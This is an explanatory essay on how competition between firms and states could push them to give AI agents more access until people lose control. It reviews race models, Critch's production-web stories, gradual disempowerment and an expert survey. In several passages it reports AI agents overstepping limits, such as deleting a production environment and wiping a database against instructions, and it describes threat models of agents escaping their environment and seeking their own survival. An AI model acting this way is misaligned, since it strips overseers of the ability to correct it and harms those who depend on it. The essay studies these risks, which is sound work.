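# Competitive pressure and the race to give AI systems real-world power

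## The argument: how competition could hand control to AI systems

Companies, armed forces and public bodies use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. An agent's access is everything its permissions and connections allow it to do, from running programs and spending money to moving a vehicle or selecting a target. People grant this access and can in principle withdraw it, but some researchers in AI safety and governance argue that competition may stop them from doing so. If each company or state fears that rivals will get more out of AI by restricting it less, each will grant more access than it would have chosen without that pressure. Together, these decisions could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, limit or switch off AI systems without unacceptable harm.

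Before today's AI agents existed, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. They treated this as a collective-action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extended the reasoning from underspending on safety to a gradual slide into dependence on AI. It also offered the opinion, without a supporting estimate, that failure to stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

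A handover gives an AI system access or decision-making power that a person had before. In a deployment race, rivals put AI systems to use sooner, or with fewer checks, than each would choose if the others waited. Hospitals, brokers and armies can be in a deployment race using software they bought, whereas only frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can compete to build the best model.

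### The chain of premises

The argument has six premises:

1. An AI system with more access is more useful.
2. Rivals who grant that access gain by it.
3. Those who hold back lose customers, funding or security.
4. Checks cost time, so competitors cut them.
5. Dependence makes the access hard to withdraw.
6. The systems, or their joint effects, then depart from what people want.

The first five are empirical claims about products, markets and organisations, and present-day evidence can count against them. The last is partly a forecast and also requires a view of what people want. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in such a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Proof of a deployment race would therefore not by itself establish dependence or departure.

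A related argument, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, does not depend on competition. In it, most decisions go to AI systems because the systems become much better than people at making them, just as human control of a car may become a disadvantage. Competition could force a handover even to a system that makes worse decisions than a person, provided the system is fast or cheap enough to win business.

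One premise of the argument is that AI systems become more useful as they are given more access. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At higher levels it selects a branch of the program, then a tool and its inputs, then whether to carry on with another step. At the top it writes and runs new code, and control has passed from the person to the system. Each step up makes the system more helpful, because it needs less guidance, but also adds risk. The ranking is conceptual and does not measure output, so it makes the premise plausible but does not show how large the benefit is. The premise would fail if people spent more time finding and fixing an agent's mistakes than the agent saved them.

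The argument assumes that those who hand power to AI gain and that those who hold back lose. These are separate claims, since in a growing market one firm can gain without another losing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares a company without AI to a clothing maker that still uses manual looms. It also cites competition for funding, using the example of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. This example shows that rivalry changed a company's structure, but not that it removed a particular check. The paper's security example is a hypothetical in which military leaders expect a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they refrain from automation, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they go ahead. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation might accept the 10 percent.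 The case depends on these figures, which are invented.

Askell and colleagues argue that this part of the chain breaks if being first brings little advantage, because companies then have less reason to trade safety for speed. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulation, and some business research finds that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) goes further and predicts a race to the top. Hospitals must answer to their patients and banks to their regulators, so both should prefer a system whose decisions they can defend, and the supplier that can show who checked its system would sell first. The paper adds that this happens only if buyers, insurers and owners ask about those checks and act on the answers.

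The disagreement depends largely on whether buyers can tell how safe a system is. Askell and colleagues doubt that most customers can do so when the system is complex, and customers who cannot judge safety have no reason to pay more for it. Evidence that wide access brought firms no extra business would refute the claim that firms gain from it. If cautious firms kept their customers and investors over several years, that would refute the claim that caution drives them away, at least in those firms' own market.

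*Competition weakens safety checks.* Testing, data curation and research into social effects all take money and time, and safer products are usually more constrained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, expects deployers to face pressure to spend less on safeguards, including limits on permissions and access, when those safeguards are costly or slow to develop. If firms kept expensive checks under heavy competition without being legally required to, that would be evidence against this premise.

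A check can also remain in place but stop working. Where a person must approve an action before a system takes it, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who face a stream of approval requests and stop paying close attention to them, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Staff at a company with no competitors would tire of such requests too. The loss of a check, whether it was removed or stopped working, is therefore weak evidence of a deployment race unless something links the loss to a rival.

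The argument assumes that organisations will come to depend on AI agents and find it hard to withdraw their access. One reason is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practised its operators become, and the less ready they are when they must step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the same now applies to people who oversee AI agents. There is some direct evidence from medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by 6% three months after they began working with AI support, though this is far from being unable to work without the tool. An organisation may also have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, or connected the AI system to infrastructure that must keep running while engineers remove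 the system. The assumption would be wrong if organisations withdrew an agent's access promptly, at modest cost and without falling behind competitors.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) holds that even if each AI system followed its own user's intentions, competition and failures of coordination could still move power to AI systems, until society as a whole no longer responded to human feedback. Andrew Critch's story of competing automated companies and the literature on "gradual disempowerment" describe in detail how this could happen. If people relied deeply on AI systems for a long period and kept noticing and correcting unwanted effects, that would be strong evidence against this premise, though no short trial could settle it.

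### Two firms and one check

Two firms that would both be better off with caution can still abandon it. Suppose they share a market worth 20, and each decides whether to keep human approval for its AI agent's actions. If both keep it or both drop it, each takes 10. If only one drops it, that firm has the faster product and takes 16, leaving 4 for its rival. Each firm that drops approval also adds an expected loss of 7 from accidents that approval would have prevented. Each firm bears 3 of that loss, whichever one caused it, and outsiders bear the remaining 1.

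If the rival keeps approval, a firm gets 10 by keeping it too and 16 − 3 = 13 by dropping it. If the rival drops approval, the firm gets 4 − 3 = 1 by keeping it and 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 by dropping it. Dropping approval is better by 3 either way, so both firms drop it and get 4 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had kept it. With the harm to outsiders included, the total falls from 20 to 6.

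This can happen even if the firms trust each other, because a firm certain that its rival will stay cautious still does better by dropping its own caution. A promise between them is fragile for the same reason. A common rule, which binds all rivals at once so that none loses ground by keeping it, would return both firms to 10.

Liability instead changes what each firm pays. Each firm would bear the full loss of 7 caused by dropping its own check, absorbing its own 3 and compensating its rival and the outsiders for the rest.

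| Outcome | Each firm bears 3 per dropped check | A firm pays the full 7 it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 10 each | 10 each |
| One firm drops it | 13 for the firm that drops, 1 for the other | 9 for the firm that drops, 4 for the other |
| Both drop it | 4 each | 3 each |

A firm now does better by keeping the approval check whatever its rival does: it gets 10 rather than 9 if the rival is cautious, and 4 rather than 3 if the rival is incautious. Dropping the check always adds 6 in sales, which is more than the 3 the firm lost before but less than the 7 it loses now. Making the firm pay only for the harm to outsiders would not be enough, because its loss would be 3 + 1 = 4, which is still less than 6.

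Gabriel Weil makes the corresponding legal argument in a commentary first published by Lawfare. He says that frontier AI creates risks its developers do not bear, and that liability deals with that problem directly. He was responding to three writers who see liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives.

The reversal depends on the firm being able to pay. An expected loss of 7 might be a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 700. A firm with assets of 500 can lose at most 500, so its expected loss is only 5. That is less than the 6 it gains by dropping the check, so it drops the check. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls such a firm judgment-proof and discusses compulsory insurance as the remedy. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge the firm 4 for the harm to others, which would bring its expected cost back to 7. The law would have to require this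 insurance, because a firm that could never pay the damages has no reason to insure against them.

It also matters which firm is liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies AI to other companies. In the model, making the provider liable strengthens its incentive to invest in safety but also lowers its profits, which leaves less money to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of safety cost. In one version, safety investment does not change and the provider charges its customers more. Courts would also have to trace each harm to the firm that caused it. This is likely to be difficult when developers, application builders and users share responsibility, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

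The result depends as much on the 16 as on the 7. If buyers valued approval enough that a firm dropping it alone took only 12, dropping it would yield 9 and keeping it 10, so neither firm would drop it, even without liability. The break-even figure is 13. *Who Can Say No?* in effect claims that the true figure is, or could be, below 13. Formal race models add time and uncertainty, but they also require an estimate of how much an incautious rival gains.

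### How a rogue system differs, and how the two combine

The more familiar route to loss of control is a rogue system, a single AI system that pursues its own goals against the people responsible for it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) compare this route with a second one. In their first threat model, an agent escapes its original environment and acquires resources on its own. In their second, an institution legitimately deploys an agent, which then works beyond its intended limits. They consider the second the nearer-term problem because it requires only existing capabilities. Drawing partly on 14 expert interviews, they describe operators who review a useful agent's work less and less critically and eventually give it authority they never meant to transfer.

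Their example is an incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the production environment, which took the service down for 13 hours. The agent did not escape human control, and service resumed. The incident shows that an AI system with broad access can cause damage just by being wrong about the best solution. It does not show whether competition had anything to do with the agent's access.

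The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first kind of scenario active loss of control and the second, in which over-reliance undermines human control, passive. It lists three factors necessary for active loss of control: AI systems that can undermine control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Competition creates that opportunity. A system with dangerous tendencies can do much less harm if nobody has connected it to cloud servers or a bank account.

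Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that economic and strategic pressure will probably push society into a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause loss of control. From then on, a trigger is enough to cause it, and that trigger could be an ordinary malfunction or a system pursuing its own goals.

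Rivalry might also make rogue systems more likely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that a system told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught. If customers reward results and cannot see the methods, the second kind will spread. This argument relies on an analogy with natural selection and assumes that developers cannot or will not screen out such behaviour.

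The two routes call for partly different remedies. Making every system faithful to its user would prevent a system from going rogue, but it would not change the situation of the two firms in the example. Giving systems narrower access would limit the damage on both routes.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues sort outcomes into three degrees by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. A deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, with human extinction as the standard case. They set the line between the first two at roughly $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for events of national significance.

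The AWS outage looks like a Deviation. So does another incident, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The database incident could count as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It would not count under a definition that requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible.

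This scale leaves out outcomes that matter to the competition argument. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and could attach an economic figure to 12. They used the same figure for both severity and persistence, so the scale cannot represent a loss of control that does little visible damage but lasts indefinitely. They also set aside human disempowerment as too uncertain, although it is the outcome that competition would most plausibly produce.

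Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity permanently disempowered when it loses both meaningful influence over its future and any realistic means of regaining that influence. This could happen while people remain alive and prosperous. Delegating decisions to an AI system does not by itself meet this standard, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

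In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a way to track the shift of control from humans to AI systems. His group's model counts how many humans and AI systems are in the coalitions that can decide an outcome, and how those numbers change over time. He says the shift might be irreversible because AI systems would have to give the power back, and people might by then lack the skills to use it.

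Some people can also lose control while others keep it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and a company may remain in control of its agent while the people affected by that agent have no say.

### Four questions for every case

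Four questions help test the argument against a real deployment. The first is who granted what access to the AI system, which identifies the handover and the people who could have refused it. The second is whether rivalry drove the decision. Convenience, cost and fatigue can lead to the same handover, so the evidence should be specific, such as a schedule changed after a competitor's launch or a stated fear of falling behind. The third is which limits the people responsible dropped, kept or restored, since a burdensome limit that survives strong competition counts against the claim that competitors cut their checks. The fourth is whether they could reverse the handover, and what they would lose by doing so. An actual withdrawal of access is better evidence of this than a contract or policy that merely permits it.

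## Two accounts of how people lose control with no rogue system

No real deployment has led all the way from competition to loss of control, so the fullest descriptions of it are hypothetical. Two have shaped the discussion, and neither depends on an AI system that plans a takeover. In March 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, published a set of short stories in which automated companies gradually crowd people out. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader process they called "gradual disempowerment", in which economies, cultures and states stop serving people because they no longer need people to function.

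### The Production Web

The main story in Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with technology companies competing to sell managers a software assistant. It analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it run their staff directly and even settle conflicts between colleagues. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at several levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that keep people in these roles begin to fall behind, so they automate too.

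The most automated firms then start to trade mainly with one another, because they respond faster and can handle more deals than firms run by people. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities form a small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, and it can run without input from outside companies. One member develops a version of the assistant that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

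Oversight gradually weakens, though nobody abolishes it. Banks run by people are too slow for the web's transactions, so the firms switch to digital currencies and regulators lose the paper trail. It is also hard to bring a legal case, because antitrust policy depends on whether consumers are worse off, and goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each firm loosely maximises production in its sector, but it is steered by a large, opaque network of parameters that training shaped years earlier. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The firms go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

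In this story, managers and boards give AI systems this access because their rivals have. They give up human management first and human banking later, and audits stop revealing much. For some years a board could still reverse the handover by rehiring managers, but its company would fall behind. The story does not specify when that option disappears.

Critch then retells the story with details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the firms spend money. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. Citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a much faster version, software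 organisations trade in a new digital currency and win the public over with free houses. This version comes closest to a rogue system, because some of the organisations secretly run news sites and armed drones visit heads of state.

The ending is always the same, which Critch explains by what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents carry it out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front picks the route, and the person in front can change many times. Persuading one walker to eat elsewhere may be harder than persuading the whole group. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because a firm that slows down loses business to one that does not, just as neither firm in the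 earlier two-firm example gained by being the only one to keep human approval.

Repairing or shutting down one AI system, or one company, would therefore not be enough. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and building more cooperative arrangements between rivals, alongside work on the systems themselves. He accepts that researchers still have to work out what "tolerable" means in each industry. He also does not think every such process is harmful. He endorses a proposal for a competitive market in regulation because he thinks it could keep pace with technology in a way that a single regulator might not.

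Two war stories in the same post apply the idea to human approval. In both, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals. In the first story, the systems retaliate automatically. In the second, people decide, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm starts the same war in both. Human approval adds no protection because the policy of deterrence has already committed the people to retaliating.

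Critch wrote all these stories, however, and chose to make them end alike, so they illustrate what a robust process would look like without showing that competition between real firms is one. The retelling with stricter regulators ends the same way only because he has the regulators give way.

### Would an automated firm still serve its owners?

In the discussion under the post, alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed a central step. An AI system is aligned if it does what the people it works for want. Christiano argued that a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as any other firm, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders. On this view, competition explains why firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but not why the results stop reaching people. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board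 as food and water ran short, and would work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and the directors correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to check in less often. It warns the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. He added that a number very close to 1 is not 1. Raising 0.9999 to the millionth power gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, effectively zero. The comparison assumes that errors compound and that nobody corrects them.

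Christiano saw this as a plain failure of alignment. A system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. He also doubted that looking after people would cost a firm much. In his example, owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest. If each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share they reinvest, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, this owner's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and their share of the total has shrunk by roughly 31%. Christiano's own rough estimate was that it would shrink by half, so this simple calculation supports his point slightly more strongly than his own figure did.

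Carl Shulman, another participant, made a political version of the objection. A few governments oversee a large share of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. They have the power to coerce companies, and they have intervened over dangers much smaller than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, leaders would hear of it and have strong reasons to bargain. Shulman nevertheless conceded to Critch that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance this century that several cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates, not based on a model.

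Someone else in the discussion pointed out that loyalty might not be enough if the systems lacked competence. Military AI systems could sincerely advise their leaders to adopt hair-trigger commitments and be wrong about how the other side would respond. Shulman thought it unlikely that leaders would irreversibly hand such power to systems so bad at forecasting war.

For Critch to be right, checks by owners must slow a firm enough that it loses its place in the market, and the errors that result from dropping those checks must go uncorrected for years. Firms and governments must also fail to agree on a common rule that would benefit all of them. For Christiano to be right, AI systems must remain loyal through long stretches without supervision, so that owners who ask for their money get it. Owners must also keep their legal rights and continue to use them. The two disagree partly about how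 much time and effort a check takes. One reader suggested that Critch pictures reviews that a small team could finish in a couple of days, which firms drop only because they slow the work, while Christiano expects reviews to become much harder as systems grow more capable. Real deployments can at least show how much time and effort checks take today.

Even if Christiano is right, his objection shows only that owners would be protected. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares gets nothing from an automated firm that is perfectly loyal to its shareholders.

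### When institutions stop needing people

Dan Hendrycks had already used evolution to explain how competition might push people aside in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He noted that natural selection requires only variation, the passing on of traits, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems could meet all of these conditions, because developers build many versions, copy what works and abandon the rest. If companies and armies keep whichever systems compete best, they may end up with systems that replace people and promote their own survival, even though nobody wanted those traits. This argument, like a similar one in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, assumes that developers do not screen out such traits.

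In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues start from the question of why markets and states serve people as well as they do. Elections and laws are part of the reason, but institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and consent, which gives people something to withhold. Workers can strike and customers can shop elsewhere. AI that replaced human labour and judgment would take away much of this leverage, even if every law stayed in force.

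In the economy, people would lose their wages first and then their role in business decisions. In culture, AI systems would produce much of what people read and watch, and could exploit their psychological weaknesses. Cultures have so far had to keep their members alive and productive to last, and that constraint would weaken once the economy no longer depended on human work. In politics, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens had a voice, and might give them no part in government even if it was well run.

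These losses would reinforce one another. A government funded by AI profits has a reason to encourage more automation, and more people would then lose their wages. People with less money have less political influence, and AI-made culture could make it harder for them to organise, or lead them to see the handover as progress. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Because the process would be global and permanent, they think it could plausibly end in human extinction. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer science professor who once led a team at Anthropic, also argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

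Competition matters less here than in Critch's story. Rivalry would speed the process up, but a monopoly could still replace its workers to save money, and a government without rivals could still stop needing its taxpayers. So evidence that people are losing influence would not show that a deployment race caused it. It would also be hard to say who gave AI systems their access, since millions of employers, officials and customers would each have made a small part of the decision. Reversing that decision would fall to the people who had lost the most bargaining power.

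### Criticisms and replies

Tom Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), contain the most detailed criticism. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. In his view, the economic part does not follow, because people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition between cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments can tax whatever is left.

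Davidson applies the same reasoning to the state. If alignment were solved, the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have truthful, highly capable advisers, so he doubts they would compete so hard that they lost everything themselves. He guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also argues that a handover would not necessarily be bad, since aligned AI might make wiser decisions than people do.

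If he is right, extinction becomes less likely, but most people are not much safer from losing control. In the outcome he finds more plausible, everyone except a small elite loses their power, which would still count as loss of control under Chin and colleagues' definition.

Kulveit answered that a legal title can outlast the power that came with it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. People might likewise own the AI economy on paper but have little influence over it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. The example shows that ownership and control can separate, but it gives little support to the idea that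 nobody would notice.

Property also depends on a state willing to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't if they lose them. A commenter defending the paper said that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The reply was that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favour the few investors who are allowed in. This again points to concentrated power rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

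The dispute over culture is about where people's preferences come from. Davidson argues that people with money decide which culture sells, and that people harmed by it will visibly do worse and be imitated less. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want to spend their money on. He points to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no wealth but still influence some of the richest people in the world. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. That helps only if the owners care how the content affects its audience, and a company that earns money from attention may not.

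Davidson also argues that a slow process would give people time to understand and correct it with AI's help. The threat also depends on AI remaining misaligned enough to disempower people but not enough to seek power. He doubts this could last long, because millions of capable AI researchers would be working on the problem. To test his view, he built the strongest version of the threat he could. In this scenario, about 20 frontier labs compete across several countries, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt beliefs that excuse the loss of control. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

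One of the paper's authors replied that leaders might accept disempowerment knowingly. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for AI inheriting everything afterward. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest, since those who refused would fall behind and might have no power left to protect later. An agreement to stop would also have to divide the gains from cooperating, and no division is obviously correct. This reply makes competition between rivals the driving force again. Davidson thought the argument was clearer in that form, as pressure to hand power to misaligned AI.

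Several people have suggested giving everyone a personal AI representative as a remedy. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit supports the idea but expects it to fall short, because companies and governments would have representatives too. At present a person can sometimes outwit a large company, since both rely on human brains. If money could buy better thinking, a citizen's cheap model would face a corporation's most expensive one. A company could also have its many AI agents share information and act together, while millions of personal agents with different goals would struggle to do so. Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One commenter proposed a public system that gives every citizen an equally powerful representative and has them debate under fixed rules, like a very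 large parliament. This would work only if the government also kept stronger private systems from overriding the result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different, sociological criticism of the work of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, feedback only ever makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and the expectation of losing control to AI could likewise set off political conflict long before AI was able to take control. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

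A defender of the competition argument would answer that staying outside puts people at a disadvantage when rivals have already gone in. Jedlička's criticism also fits Critch less well, since citizens in one of Critch's stories do resist, though Critch assumes that they fail. It is an empirical question how strong and how early resistance would be, and Jedlička does not claim that it would always succeed. His list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, by which earlier choices become hard to undo.

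### What 272 experts expected

Competition also figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, but participants rated the severity only of risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts judged each one.

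One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race to build and deploy systems for economic or strategic advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

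| Risk | Mean severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, between "substantial" and "severe", although experts gave several other risks a higher chance of catastrophe. The 16.6% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

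The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half when experts assumed practical, cost-effective mitigations, a steeper proportional fall than for the other risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot show whether experts considered a risk easier to reduce or simply started from a higher figure. A higher starting figure does not explain this fall well, because dangerous capabilities started higher and fell by a smaller proportion. But the scenario also assumes that companies and governments make the effort to adopt the mitigations. The experts did not estimate how likely that was, and a collective-action problem is a reason to doubt it.

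The percentages are also less reliable than they seem. Volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. An accident costing $100 billion would count as a catastrophe under the survey's definition, even if people stayed fully in control of AI. Slow losses of influence fit the scale poorly, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found gradual social and economic shifts harder to picture than attacks.

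## Models and experiments on racing

Critch and Christiano disagreed about how severely competition disadvantages cautious actors, a question that stories cannot settle. Formal models can at least show which assumptions make racing the best choice, and experiments show what people or AI systems do under rules that reward racing. Most of this work is about the race to develop powerful AI, so only some of it applies to companies deciding how much access to give their existing systems.

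### A race that careless teams can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore beat a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions.

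Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/μ. But it also raises the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n, so it loses ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

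In the model, adding teams lowers safety because each team wins less often, and so bears the consequences of its own carelessness less often. Enmity between teams also lowers safety. Safety rises with μ, which sets how widely teams can differ in capability, because skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins when the differences are large.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model of the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but it must cut its precautions enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. The narrower its lead, the more it cuts. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

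| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first and reports the surprising result that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 10 instead of 2, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

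### Why firms might race at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), the danger depends on the winning firm's ratio of speed to safety. A catastrophe hurts every firm. If there is none, the winner takes a prize.

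If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm has less to spend and less influence on who wins, which weakens its incentive to race. But each firm also wins less often, and its own lack of safety matters only if it wins, so its incentive to invest in safety weakens too, as in the calculation above. On balance, firms shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

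Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing. In an invented example, the winner has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 50. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, while the expected value of losing to a rival is −0.4 × 100 = −40. A firm that expects its rivals to go ahead would rather have −10 than −40, so it races too.

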